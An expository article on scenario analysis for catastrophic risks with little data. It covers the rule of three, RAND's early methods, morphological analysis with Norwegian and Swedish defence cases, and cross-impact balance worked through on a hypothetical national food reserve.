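# Scenario analysis for catastrophic risks with little data: explicit chains of reasoning, consistency checks, and how they compare with expert judgement

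## Why data run out, and what scenario analysis does instead

Scenario analysis is a way to reason about events that nobody can study from past cases. An analyst lists what is uncertain, writes down assumptions about how one event leads to another, checks that the assumptions are consistent, and works out what follows from them. The method developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the United States Air Force, as a way to study nuclear war. Large companies adopted it in the 1970s, and researchers have since applied it to energy policy, carbon emissions and technological change.

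Scenario analysis is most useful for low-data catastrophic risks, meaning possible very large-scale harms with no past cases, or too few to estimate their frequency. Insurers can price house fire coverage because houses burn every day. Nobody has comparable data on nuclear wars between great powers, or on years in which harvests failed on every continent.

### What a clean record allows

If a disaster has never happened, that is some evidence that it is unlikely, and statisticians can quantify this. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability *p* in every year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* years in a row without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a good approximation once *n* passes 30 or so. If *p* were higher than that, a run of *n* years without a catastrophe would be surprising, in the sense of having a chance below 5%.

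This is the rule of three, best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of a zero complication rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests. The true risk could still be as high as 3%.

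An upper limit is pessimistic, so a planner may also want a best guess. The usual estimate (events divided by trials) is zero when no events have occurred, which doesn't help with decisions. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5*n*), which approximates the value that keeps the largest expected error as small as possible.

These formulas leave the risk of nuclear catastrophe very uncertain. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, counts 77 years from the first nuclear weapon in 1945 to the time of writing. The rule of three allows an annual risk of global nuclear catastrophe of up to 3/77, or just under 4%. At that rate, a catastrophe would become more likely than not within eighteen years. Baum's own formula, 1/(3*n*), gives about 0.4% per year from the same 77 years, one-ninth as much. The true risk could be well below both figures.

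Longer records are more useful, up to a point. By Baum's formula, 200,000 years of human survival imply a chance of about 2 in a million per year that a constant natural hazard, such as an asteroid, will wipe out the species. Baum presents this calculation mainly to warn against relying on it. It assumes that the risk has stayed the same, but civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and global civilisation is far younger. The survival of Stone Age bands through a volcanic winter is poor evidence about whether world trade would survive one. The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to write down an extinction, although Baum notes that earlier researchers found the correction for this to be small.

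Waiting for more data would not solve the problem. Showing by the rule of three that an annual risk is below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the weapons, crops and governments at the end of that period would have little in common with those at the start.

### A food reserve, and the terms of the method

In a hypothetical case, a country that imports half its grain must decide whether to store a year's supply of food in case harvests collapse worldwide. Its government has sixty years of good records of world harvests, with no collapse in any of them. The rule of three therefore allows an annual risk of up to 5%, while the best-guess formula of Quigley and colleagues gives about 1 in 150. The government would probably start building silos if it believed the risk was 5%, but it might prefer to spend the money on hospitals if it thought the risk was a hundred times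 smaller. Sixty years of records are too few to show which belief is right.

Scenario analysis breaks the event into *factors*, which are uncertain things that affect the outcome. Each factor has *states*, the values it might take. The government could begin with three factors: the world harvest (normal, poor or collapsed), the exporting countries (selling grain, or banning all sales abroad) and its own imports (enough, or too little). A *scenario* combines one state from each factor, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 scenarios here. The reserve is not a factor, because the government chooses it.

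A scenario in this sense describes a possible future state and is not a forecast. At RAND, the word originally meant a story about how events might lead from the present to some future situation. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces the change to two corporate planners of the 1970s, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell, who described alternative future states and left open the steps that might lead there. They already disagreed about using probabilities. Wilson's team attached intuitive probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market, while Wack's team attached none to its two futures for oil. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) is an example of technical work that still uses the stricter definition, in which a scenario assigns one state to each factor.

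The story has not disappeared, however. It returns as an argument. A *premise* is an assumption that serves as a step in an argument, and a *deductive chain* is an argument whose conclusion must hold if all its premises hold. For the food reserve, a chain might run:

1. If the world harvest collapses, exporting countries ban all sales of grain abroad.
2. If exporters ban all sales, the country's imports are too small to feed its people.
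3. If imports are too small and there is no reserve, people starve.
4. Therefore, if the world harvest collapses and there is no reserve, people starve.

The argument is valid because nobody can accept the three premises and consistently reject the conclusion. Even an argument with absurd premises can be valid, since validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. Here the second premise is safe, since a country that needs to buy half its grain cannot manage when nobody will sell. The first is a guess about politics, and one large exporter might keep supplying its allies. In that case, the argument would still be valid but would no longer give a reason to believe its conclusion, which might still be true for other reasons. Logicians call a valid argument with true premises "sound".

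Most reasoning about the future is inductive. Carnap, the philosopher of science, described inductive reasoning as inference whose conclusion goes beyond the content of its premises and so cannot be certain, such as a meteorologist's prediction of tomorrow's weather. A deductive chain moves all of that uncertainty into the premises, where a sceptical minister can point to the one she doubts.

### Three checks that share the name "consistency"

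A set of assumptions should be consistent before anyone draws conclusions from it. But analysts use "consistent" for at least three different properties, and a scenario or a set of estimates can have one without having another.

The weakest kind of consistency is the absence of contradiction. "Exporters ban all sales" contradicts "imports are enough" in a country that depends on imports. Excluding that combination removes three of the twelve scenarios, one for each state of the harvest.

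Mutual causal support is a stricter test than the absence of contradiction. The scenario in which the world harvest collapses, exporters keep selling and imports are enough contains no contradiction, but a collapsed harvest would put exporting governments under heavy pressure to keep grain at home, so one part of the scenario works against another. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, turns this idea into a rule. Experts score how strongly each state of a factor promotes or hinders each state of the other factors. A scenario is consistent only if, for every factor, the combined influence of the others favours no other state more strongly than the one in the scenario. This rule can exclude most combinations. In Weimer-Jehle's small example, five people who influence one another's opinions can each agree, disagree or be indifferent, and only two of the 243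 possible combinations pass.

Coherence is a property of probabilities, not of the events they describe. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a harvest collapse in the next decade at 2%, and the chance of a collapse followed by an export ban at 3%. A collapse can be followed by a ban, and each number looks reasonable alone, but the two estimates can't both be right because every case of a collapse followed by a ban is also a case of a collapse.

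These differences matter when analysts call their scenarios "internally consistent". If they only removed contradictions, they may have kept many futures that would not last. If they tested for mutual support, they relied on experts' scores, and wrong scores can rule out a real danger. Coherent probabilities can also be wildly wrong. For example, an adviser can give a harvest collapse next year a 90% chance, and no collapse 10%, without breaking any rule of probability. A set of assumptions that passes all three checks is fit to reason with but may still be false.

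### Two answers from RAND

The people who first needed such methods had very little data. Herman Kahn joined RAND in 1947 and worked there on military strategy and war games as a civilian theorist. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* argues that theory mattered more than experience in the nuclear age, because nobody had fought the kind of war that planners expected. Kahn therefore wrote scenarios of such wars, with casualty estimates and descriptions of how survivors would ration contaminated food.

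Kahn defended the practice in "The Use of Scenarios", an essay from *The Year 2000*, the 1967 book he wrote with Anthony J. Wiener. The Hudson Institute, the think tank he founded in 1961, has put the essay online. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, ranks the book among the most famous products of professional futurism. Kahn lists seven uses for scenarios. They draw attention to a wider range of possibilities and weaken the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present. They dramatise those possibilities. They make the analyst work through details that he could avoid by staying abstract, and they let a reader consider psychological, economic, political and military factors together. They can illustrate a principle in simplified form, or explore how a real crisis such as Suez or Berlin might have turned out differently. Finally,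 they can serve as artificial "case histories" that make up "to some degree" for the shortage of real ones, which is the use most relevant to missing data.

An invented case can show that a sequence of events is possible or that a plan has a gap. But it adds no years of observation, so a planner who has written a hundred nuclear war scenarios knows no more than before about how often such wars happen.

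Kahn also answers two criticisms of scenarios. The first is that they are paranoid, since only an unjustifiably suspicious mind could dream up such plots and provocations. Kahn replies that such events do happen and that a planner's job is to consider the many ways things can go wrong, though he concedes that a particular scenario may contain paranoid ideas. The second, more serious criticism is that scenarios may be so divorced from reality that they mislead. Kahn replies that a scenario is not a predictive device, that critics cannot be sure what to rule out when the future is unknown, and that they should blame an unrealistic scenario itself rather than the method. He also warns against considering only what seems plausible, since events often occur that observers would have dismissed beforehand.

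This defence only partly works. If critics cannot know that a scenario has lost touch with reality, neither can its author, and Kahn offers no way to find out. He also admits that scenarios may help little or not at all with the possibilities they leave out. A vivid story about one route to war can easily draw attention away from a duller but more likely one.

Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher, two logicians in RAND's mathematics division, approached the same shortage of data through the philosophy of science. They had to deal with the doctrine that explanation and prediction are symmetrical, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had defended in 1948, as Rescher (2005) describes in *Studies in 20th Century Philosophy*. On this view, explaining an event means deducing it from causal laws and the conditions that held beforehand, and predicting it means making the same deduction before it happens.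 Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, calls this the covering-law model. If it were the only legitimate form of prediction, nobody could predict anything about nuclear war, because there are no laws to deduce it from.

Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, accept the symmetry between explanation and prediction for the exact sciences but deny it for the inexact ones, in which they include engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. They argue that prediction in these fields needs its own methods, and recommend the systematic use of expert judgement and "pseudoexperimentation", meaning simulation and war-gaming. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, describe Helmer's underlying theses that a prediction does not require strict logical derivation and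 that experts' tacit, personal knowledge is crucial to foresight.

In *The Future as an Object of Research*, Rescher justifies relying on experts largely by elimination. Extrapolating past trends fails where change is fast, and no one had yet built adequate mathematical models of social or technical change. That left experts, who can use background knowledge they cannot fully put into words to sense a cause whose effects are only beginning to show. This argument supports experts as the best tool available, but it does not show that they were accurate. It is also weaker for catastrophes, since an expert on nuclear war had no more experience of one than anyone else. Rescher himself names further obstacles. Chance events with outsized effects, such as the assassination of a key political figure, are hard to predict specifically, and a public forecast can change what it describes. If the government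 in the food example announced that it expected a collapse, exporters might start hoarding at once.

Kahn used imagined cases in place of missing ones, and Helmer and Rescher used trained judgement in place of missing laws. Each approach helps with the other's weakness. Nobody is an expert on worldwide harvest collapse, but some people know crop disease, grain markets or the politics of export bans. A scenario divided into factors gives each of them a question they are competent to answer, and their answers can then serve as premises. The derivation from those premises can be as strict as Hempel wanted, although the premises are informed judgements instead of laws. Helmer's own contribution to the study of how to collect such judgements was Delphi, a procedure of repeated anonymous questionnaires.

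### The order of work

The analysis of the food reserve has five stages: list, check, derive, quantify and decide. The government's analysts first list the factors, their states and the assumptions that connect them, including those that seem too obvious to write down. They then check the list for contradictions before drawing conclusions, because in ordinary logic anything follows from contradictory premises, and a careless analyst could "prove" both that the reserve is vital and that it is useless. Next they derive what the remaining assumptions imply, using chains like the one above or a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the disaster to the failures that could cause it. They attach probabilities only after this, because until then they cannot tell which numbers the decision depends on. If only a collapsed harvest would empty the shops, for example, they do not need a precise probability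 for a poor one. They may not need exact numbers to decide, either, because a cheap enough reserve could be worth holding whether the risk is 1 in 150 or 1 in 1,000.

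## Listing the assumptions and removing contradictions

General morphological analysis is a procedure for listing assumptions and removing contradictions between them. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed it in the 1930s and 1940s to lay out every form that a problem could take ("morphology" means the study of form). He used it to classify astronomical objects, develop jet and rocket engines, and think about the law of space travel. In the early 1990s, the Swedish Defence Research Agency began developing a similar method for problems that nobody could usefully express in numbers. Ritchey (2009), in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*, recalls that the Swedish team thought its method was new and only later learned of Zwicky's work.

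### Building the field

Analysts first word the question as exactly as the subject allows. They then choose the factors that bear on it and list the possible states of each factor. The states should cover every possibility and exclude one another, so that exactly one must turn out to be true. Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, recommends starting with the two extremes and filling in the range between them. Combining one state from each factor in every possible way gives the *morphological field*, which contains all the scenarios that the lists can express, whether or not they make sense.

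The government in the food example can improve on its first list. Its factors for exporters and for imports largely measured the same thing, so its analysts merge them into one and add two factors about what happens at home:

- World harvest loss: small, moderate or severe.
- Trade: open or closed.
- Substitute foods, which do not depend on the main grain harvest: production grows fast or slowly.
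- Rationing: works, meaning that everyone gets enough to live on, or fails.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 scenarios. The analysts then check whether each pair of states from different factors could exist together, a step called *cross-consistency assessment*. If two states cannot coexist, no scenario containing both can happen, so ruling out one pair can remove thousands of scenarios from a large field.

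Suppose there are *k* factors, and that factor *i* has *v*ᵢ states. Then:

- number of scenarios = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ
- number of pairwise checks = the sum of *v*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ over every pair of different factors *i* and *j*

There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of factors, so if every factor has *v* states, the formulas become *v*ᵏ and *v*² × *k*(*k* − 1)/2. An extra factor with *v* states multiplies the number of scenarios by *v*, but it adds only *v* checks for each state already on the list. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives the figures for factors with four states each:

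| Factors | Pairwise checks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 96 | 256 |
| 6 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

This saves no work in a small field. The food example needs 30 checks for only 24 scenarios, and a fifth factor with two states would bring both numbers to 48. Its analysts could simply read every scenario. That is rarely practical, because a typical field has between 50,000 and 5 million combinations, according to Ritchey (2004) in *Strategic Decision Support using Computerised Morphological Analysis*.

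### Three grounds for deleting a pair

Ritchey allows three reasons for ruling out a pair of states. The first is logical contradiction. In a 1990s model of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, one policy option placed shelters only in the largest cities, and another gave everyone in Sweden the same quality of shelter. These two options contradict each other by definition.

Empirical exclusions rest on knowledge of the world. A study at a disaster research centre in Kobe, Japan, matched types of hazard with ways of reducing risk. It ruled out preventing earthquakes because, as Ritchey notes, people don't yet know how to do it, even though the idea contains no contradiction.

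Normative exclusions, including those made on ethical grounds, concern what people ought to do. When Swedish fire chiefs and engineers helped model preparedness for accidents with hazardous materials, they pointed out that a rescue service could easily own specialised equipment without training anyone to use it. They considered this a bad use of expensive equipment, so the model excludes it.

Only logical exclusions are deductive. Anyone who accepts the definitions of the two shelter policies must accept that they conflict, whatever the facts about Sweden. An empirical exclusion is inductive, so a new discovery could overturn it. A normative exclusion rejects something as unacceptable without showing that it is impossible. A government can rule out its own policies this way, but it cannot assume that an enemy will share its scruples. Ritchey advises analysts to use normative exclusions with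 great care and to label them.

Once the analysts have ruled out certain pairs of assumptions, the list of remaining scenarios follows deductively. But they decide which pairs to exclude mostly by informed opinion. Ritchey reports that logical contradictions usually account for only a small portion of the exclusions in a model.

### From 24 scenarios to 14

The government's analysts rule out three pairs. Severe loss with open trade removes four scenarios. Small loss with failed rationing removes another four. Small loss with closed trade also covers four, but two of these have already gone because rationing fails in them. That makes ten deletions and leaves fourteen scenarios:

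| Harvest loss | Trade | Substitute foods | Rationing | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | open | fast or slow | works | 2 |
| Moderate | open or closed | fast or slow | works or fails | 8 |
| Severe | closed | fast or slow | works or fails | 4 |

The three deletions rest on common sense rather than logic. They assume that governments keep grain at home when it is scarce, that rationing is easy when grain is plentiful, and that no government bans exports in a good year. Writing such assumptions down can make a guess look like a finding. The first deletion repeats the doubtful premise about export bans from the deductive chain. Every severe scenario left in the table therefore has closed trade, and a reader who sees only the table might think the analysis had proved the premise.

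Deleting the combination of small loss and closed trade is the least justified of the deletions. A war, a blockade or panic could stop the grain trade in a year of good harvests, and the country would then go hungry. A reserve would help in that case, so deleting it weakens the argument for building one.

Removing the ban on small loss with closed trade is not enough to reverse its effects. If the analysts allow that combination again, only two scenarios return, and rationing works in both. The two worst scenarios, with no imports and failed rationing, stay deleted because another rule excludes failed rationing when the loss is small. That rule made sense only because everyone assumed that a small loss meant plenty of food, and so open trade. Ritchey warns about this mistake: two factors may constrain each other only through a third, and analysts who also ban the pair directly restrict the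 field twice. Analysts should check whether the connection between each pair of factors is direct.

Zwicky marked each pair as either possible or impossible, while Ritchey normally adds a middle mark for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched, so that they can be flagged instead of deleted. (Scoring how strongly factors influence each other allows finer distinctions.) All three pairs in the food example should get the middle mark. The government would then have more scenarios to read, but it would keep all 24, with warnings on ten of them.

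### Norway's security challenges and Sweden's nuclear plants

Norwegian defence planners have used a morphological field since 2006, long enough to compare it with later events. A small group of experts developed it to classify every external security challenge to Norway, for a defence review completed in 2007. They asked who might threaten the country, with what goal, by what method and with what means. Johansen reports that they identified four types of actor, four goals, eight methods and six means, which gave 768 possible combinations. They checked 176 pairs of options for contradictions, which left 12 combinations. The group sorted these into six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations.

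The group ruled out pairing a state with military control over the whole of Norway. Johansen grants that states in general can conquer countries, but Russia was the only candidate, and the group judged that it lacked the forces to take all of Norway against Norwegian and NATO defences. This also removed every scenario with regime change as its goal, since the group thought that regime change required full control of the territory.

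Johansen (2022), in *Hva trenger vi scenarioer til og hvilke scenarioer trenger vi?*, checks the old field against later events. Russia's attack on Georgia in 2008 fitted the class of strategic attack. The terrorist attacks in Norway on 22 July 2011 matched one of the twelve combinations, in which an individual seeks political change by attacking infrastructure and civilians with non-military means. These matches are encouraging, but the test is not very demanding, because states as broad as "political concessions" will fit many events after the fact. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was much harder to place, because at first nobody could be sure who the soldiers were, what they wanted, or whether this was a military attack.

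The institute responded by rebuilding the field. In *Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging*, Johansen (2022) uses two types of actor, three goals, nine methods and six means, which give 324 combinations. Although the new field is less than half the size of the old one, 32 combinations remain after the 135 checks it needs. These form nine classes, which include unconventional warfare and influence operations.

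Sweden's Nuclear Power Inspectorate wanted scenarios for attacks on nuclear facilities. Ritchey reports that 2,154 of more than a million combinations passed the consistency checks. With software, a user can fix some states and see which others remain possible. Fixing "one person/insider" as the attacker and "stop operations" as the aim, for example, leaves 24 scenarios. The software keeps a planner from forgetting a combination, but it can only return what the deletions allow. If the food analysts fix "rationing fails", they get six scenarios, all with a moderate or severe harvest loss, because they had already deleted the combinations in which rationing fails after a small loss.

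The Swedish model kept less than 0.25% of its possible combinations, and the first Norwegian one kept 1.6%. Ritchey gives 1 to 10% as the usual range, but notes that models of the long-term future often keep far more because it is hard to rule out distant developments with confidence. A low share is not a fault in itself, and the share tends to fall as factors are added. But when a study of unprecedented events rules out nearly all combinations, readers should check what justifies the analysts' confidence.

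### Vague states, hidden conflicts and missing worlds

Pairwise checking is good at exposing vague language. "Severe loss" could mean that a fifth of the world's grain fails or that four-fifths does, and open trade is plausible after the smaller loss but hardly after the larger. A group cannot judge the pair until it settles the meaning, which is why Ritchey calls the first round of checks a "garbage detector". He also suggests merging neighbouring states that receive the same marks in every check, and splitting a state that turns out to be too broad. These tests work less well when everyone shares the same vague idea. For example, after Russia annexed Crimea, a 2018 revision of the Norwegian scenarios added a class called "subversion". Johansen later abandoned it because it described an intention, which almost any means could serve, and because nobody had said when Norwegian society would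 count as destabilised.

Clearly defined states can still conflict. Johansen warns that a set of states can be inconsistent as a whole even when every pair in it is consistent, so someone has to read the scenarios that pass the pairwise check one by one. Suppose the food analysts decide that "severe" means most of the crop fails, at home as well as abroad. Severe loss can occur with slow substitutes, and the result is famine. Rationing can work despite a severe loss if substitutes arrive fast, or with slow substitutes if the loss is small. But in a country without a reserve, rationing cannot work when the loss is severe and substitutes are slow, because there would be too little food to share out. One of the fourteen scenarios combines all three states. The analysts should mark it as possible only with a reserve and keep it, because stored grain would determine whether people starve.

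Reading through the remaining combinations will not reveal a factor that nobody listed. Fault trees have the same problem when a cause is omitted. The food field has no factor for what ruined the harvest. A crop disease might spare other plants, but volcanic ash that blocks the sun could ruin the substitutes too. The revised Norwegian field has a similar gap. It again rules out the occupation of the whole country, assuming that Norway stays in NATO and that NATO keeps its conventional military superiority over Russia. The same report describes considerable uncertainty about how NATO would respond to an attack on Norway, and accepts that NATO might become an alliance in name only. But the field has no factor for NATO's reliability, so none of the 32 scenarios shows what Russia could do if the alliance failed.

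Planners have ruled out events that later happened. Johansen gives the example of the German offensive through the Ardennes in May 1940, which defenders had dismissed because they thought the terrain unsuitable or impassable for mechanised forces. The revised Norwegian field came out in January 2022, and none of its remaining scenarios for Norway includes regime change as the attacker's goal. By 9 March, Johansen was writing about a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine with that declared aim. Ukraine was not in NATO, so the invasion does not prove that planners were wrong to exclude such an attack on Norway, and Johansen argues that it would be mainly a matter for NATO's own planning. But excluding it is safe only to the extent that Norway can rely on NATO.

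Johansen's main defence of the method is that every exclusion is explicit, so anyone who changes an assumption can see which scenarios to put back. This requires a record of the reasons for each decision. Ritchey tells analysts to write these down during the session, before they forget them, both for the pairs they allow and for those they forbid. Outsiders cannot always see the full record. The Norwegian report only summarises its reasons because the full assessments would be too long to print, and in 2009 the details of the consistency checks behind several Swedish military models were still restricted.

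## Testing whether the assumptions support one another

Removing contradictory pairs of assumptions leaves every scenario that could exist, including many that would not last more than a few weeks. Cross-impact balance, which Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001, scores how the assumptions influence one another and keeps only the scenarios whose assumptions support one another. It suits problems in which experts know roughly which factors influence which others, but nobody can write down the equations. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, places the method between thinking about the future and simulating it mathematically.

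### Scores, totals and the rule

The scores usually run from −3 to +3. A positive score means one state promotes another, a negative score means it hinders the other, and zero means it has no direct influence.

To test a scenario, the analysts add up the scores that its states give to each state on the list, including those outside the scenario. The scenario is consistent if each of its states has the highest total within its own factor, or ties for it.

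In symbols, let *z*ᵢ be the state that the scenario assigns to factor *i*, and let *C*ᵢⱼ(*k*, *l*) be the score that state *k* of factor *i* gives to state *l* of factor *j*. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor *j* and every state *l* of that factor,

Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*)

The left side is the total for the state in the scenario, and the right side is the total for any alternative. Factors normally don't influence themselves, so *C*ⱼⱼ is zero. Weimer-Jehle compares a consistent scenario to heavy objects at rest in valleys, since nothing pushes any factor to change state while the others stay as they are.

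### The food example as a matrix

A cut-down version of the food example is small enough to check by hand. It has three factors with two states each: harvest loss (moderate M or severe S), trade (open O or closed C) and rationing (works W or fails F). Suppose the government's analysts agree on these scores, where each row shows the influence of one state on the states in the columns:

| | M | S | O | C | W | F |
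|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate loss (M) | – | – | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Severe loss (S) | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Open trade (O) | +1 | −1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Closed trade (C) | −1 | +1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Rationing works (W) | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| Rationing fails (F) | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

The strongest influence is the effect of a severe harvest loss on trade. Closed trade in turn makes harvests worse, because farmers can no longer import fertiliser and seed. Effective rationing helps keep trade open, because a country that shares its food calmly does not panic-buy and alarm exporters. Rationing has no effect on the harvest.

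In each row, the two scores for a factor add up to zero. The method does not require this, but Weimer-Jehle recommends it because anything that promotes one state of a factor should hinder the others. The convention also simplifies the test in this example, since a state passes if its total is zero or more.

| Scenario | Harvest total | Trade total | Rationing total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
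| M-O-W | +1 | +2 | +2 | consistent |
| M-O-F | +1 | 0 | −2 | rationing fails the test |
| M-C-W | −1 | −2 | 0 | harvest and trade fail the test |
| M-C-F | −1 | 0 | 0 | harvest fails the test |
| S-O-W | −1 | −1 | 0 | harvest and trade fail the test |
| S-O-F | −1 | −3 | 0 | harvest and trade fail the test |
| S-C-W | +1 | +1 | −2 | rationing fails the test |
| S-C-F | +1 | +3 | +2 | consistent |

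Scenario S-C-W combines a severe harvest loss, closed trade and working rationing. Closed trade supports the severe loss. The severe loss adds 2 to the score for closed trade and working rationing subtracts 1, so closed trade still has the higher total. But the severe loss and closed trade each subtract 1 from the score for working rationing. The scenario is inconsistent because working rationing totals −2, while failed rationing totals +2.

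Only two of the eight scenarios are consistent, a manageable crisis and a famine. Ruling out the pair of severe loss and open trade would have removed only two scenarios. In larger fields, the consistency check can remove a larger share. The main teaching example in Weimer-Jehle's book, an imaginary country called Somewhereland, has 486 possible scenarios, of which ten are consistent.

### What a single score can change

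Suppose one of the analysts objects that people cooperate in a disaster, and changes the influence of a severe loss on working rationing from −1 to +3, with −3 for failed rationing. The total for working rationing in S-C-W is then +3 − 1 = +2, so that scenario becomes consistent and S-C-F no longer is. This one change removes the famine from the list, even though that scenario matters to the decision about the reserve.

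The analysts need to settle this disagreement only where it changes which versions pass the consistency check. When the loss is severe, only the version with failed rationing passes at scores from −3 to 0. At +1 the two versions tie, so both pass, and from +2 upwards only the version with working rationing passes. Choosing between −2 and −1 therefore makes no difference, but choosing between 0 and +2 determines whether the government's results include a famine.

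A less drastic change brings back a different dangerous scenario. Suppose the analysts decide that trade has no real effect on this year's harvest, because the crops are already in the ground, and replace the four scores for that effect with zeros. Both harvest states then pass in every scenario, and M-C-F becomes consistent too. In that scenario, the country goes hungry after a moderate harvest loss because trade has closed and rationing has failed. The original matrix excluded it only because the analysts had assumed that closed trade would produce a severe loss.

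The scores are judgements, and even small ones can affect the result. Critics of earlier cross-impact methods had already objected to basing complex calculations on expert judgements. Cross-impact balance is at least simple enough to repeat by hand. Weimer-Jehle also proves that some differences between experts' scores don't affect the result. Adding the same number to all the scores for one state's influence on the states of another factor changes nothing. Neither does multiplying every score for influences on a particular factor by the same positive number, so an expert who habitually uses large numbers doesn't change the result if she scores all the influences on that factor herself.

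Sharing the scoring among experts removes this protection. In the version where people cooperate, suppose that a trade specialist scores the effect of closed trade on working rationing as −3, meaning what a colleague meant by −1. The severe loss gives +3, the total falls to zero, and the famine returns to the list only because the two experts used the scale differently. Experts who score the same column need to agree beforehand on what each number means.

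Real disagreements between experts need different treatment. Weimer-Jehle describes several options, including adding the experts' matrices together and evaluating each matrix separately. For catastrophes, separate evaluation is safer. If two experts give −1 for the effect of a severe loss on working rationing and a third gives +3, adding their matrices leaves only S-C-F among the severe scenarios. The scenario that the third expert's scores support is dropped, although nobody has shown that she is wrong. If two experts were optimistic and one pessimistic, adding the matrices would remove the famine scenario instead.

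Unbalanced scores can also create false certainty. Weimer-Jehle discusses a matrix on an emerging country's social development that has only one consistent scenario, and considers unbalanced scoring as a possible cause. He concedes that the method studies mental models of reality, not reality itself. This is a serious limit for catastrophic risks with little data, where nobody can check the scores against past cases.

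Adding scores can let a strong influence outweigh a physical limit that it could not overcome in reality. In the changed matrix, cooperation adds 3 to the score for working rationing, and closed trade subtracts only 1. But cooperation cannot make rationing work when there is too little food to share. Weimer-Jehle proves that a suitable matrix can represent any system with a finite number of states, including one with such limits, though it may need extra factors and states. The proof does not help analysts who miss a limit, so they should still remove impossible combinations separately.

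### Worlds that do not last

Some researchers who study social change object to using consistency as a standard, because change often begins with inconsistencies. The scenario with a severe loss and open trade, for example, may last only for the two months between the first reports of a failed harvest and the first export bans, but the government could still buy grain during that time. Many deaths in famines, wars and epidemics also occur while the surrounding systems are still changing, so a method that keeps only stable scenarios can miss the catastrophe and describe only its aftermath.

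In cross-impact balance, analysts can follow an unsettled scenario by replacing each losing state with the state that has the highest total, testing the new scenario, and repeating. Starting from M-C-F in the original matrix, the harvest changes to severe and the process stops at S-C-F, the famine. Starting from M-C-W, the process never stops, because harvest and trade both change, which gives S-O-W, and then both change back.

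The steps depend on which rule the analysts use to make the changes, so they don't necessarily show the order in which events would happen. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules, which can produce different cycles but always lead to the same consistent scenarios. If the analysts change only the factor that fits worst, M-C-W turns into M-O-W in a single step and the cycle disappears. To choose the rule that matches real events, they would need to know how fast governments close borders compared with how fast harvests fail, and the scores don't include that information.

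Another remedy is to tolerate small inconsistencies. Weimer-Jehle treats an inconsistency as significant only if it reaches a threshold that depends on the number of factors. He also adds outside surprises to a matrix, such as a global economic crisis in Somewhereland. The food analysts could do this with a volcanic eruption, fixing the harvest at severe and testing only trade and rationing. The harvest would then no longer need support from the other factors, which is reasonable because they don't affect whether a volcano erupts.

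*An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) addresses the objection about transitions more directly by dividing the future into periods. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* at ZIRIUS, University of Stuttgart, lists a project that builds scenarios in several stages to allow for changes of path and disruptions. With separate periods, the food analysts could put open trade in the first two months and closed trade in the rest of the year. They would also need to judge how influences change from one period to the next, which would strengthen the objection about guesswork.

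### Climate storylines and global crises

The best-known test of published scenarios concerns climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which describes four storylines about how the world might develop. Six modelling teams turned these into 40 scenarios of future emissions. The IPCC called all 40 equally valid and assigned no probabilities to them.

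Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balance to check the published storylines. They reconstructed the assumptions about how the scenario elements influence one another, then scored the storylines for consistency. Schweizer classes cross-impact balance as a disaggregation technique because it replaces a single judgement about a whole storyline with many smaller judgements about its parts.

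The four main storylines varied widely in their internal consistency, which makes it harder to treat them as equally valid if one accepts the scores. Schweizer and Kriegler also used the matrix to build and rank a very large number of other combinations, which the storyline writers had not necessarily considered. They found that the IPCC's set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

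This second finding is more useful for catastrophic risk because the test identified dangerous futures that deserved more coverage, whereas people usually think of consistency tests as a way to shorten a list of scenarios. The result still depends on the scores, and another group of experts might have produced a different ranking. But readers can reasonably ask why a scenario set contains so few examples of a bad future that appears internally consistent.

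Climate researchers later used the same approach for the successors to these storylines. They ranked about 1.5 million combinations of trends in 13 factors and worked with the 1,000 most consistent, a less strict rule than accepting only perfect scores. Song, Zhang and Lu apply the method to scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition Scenarios*.

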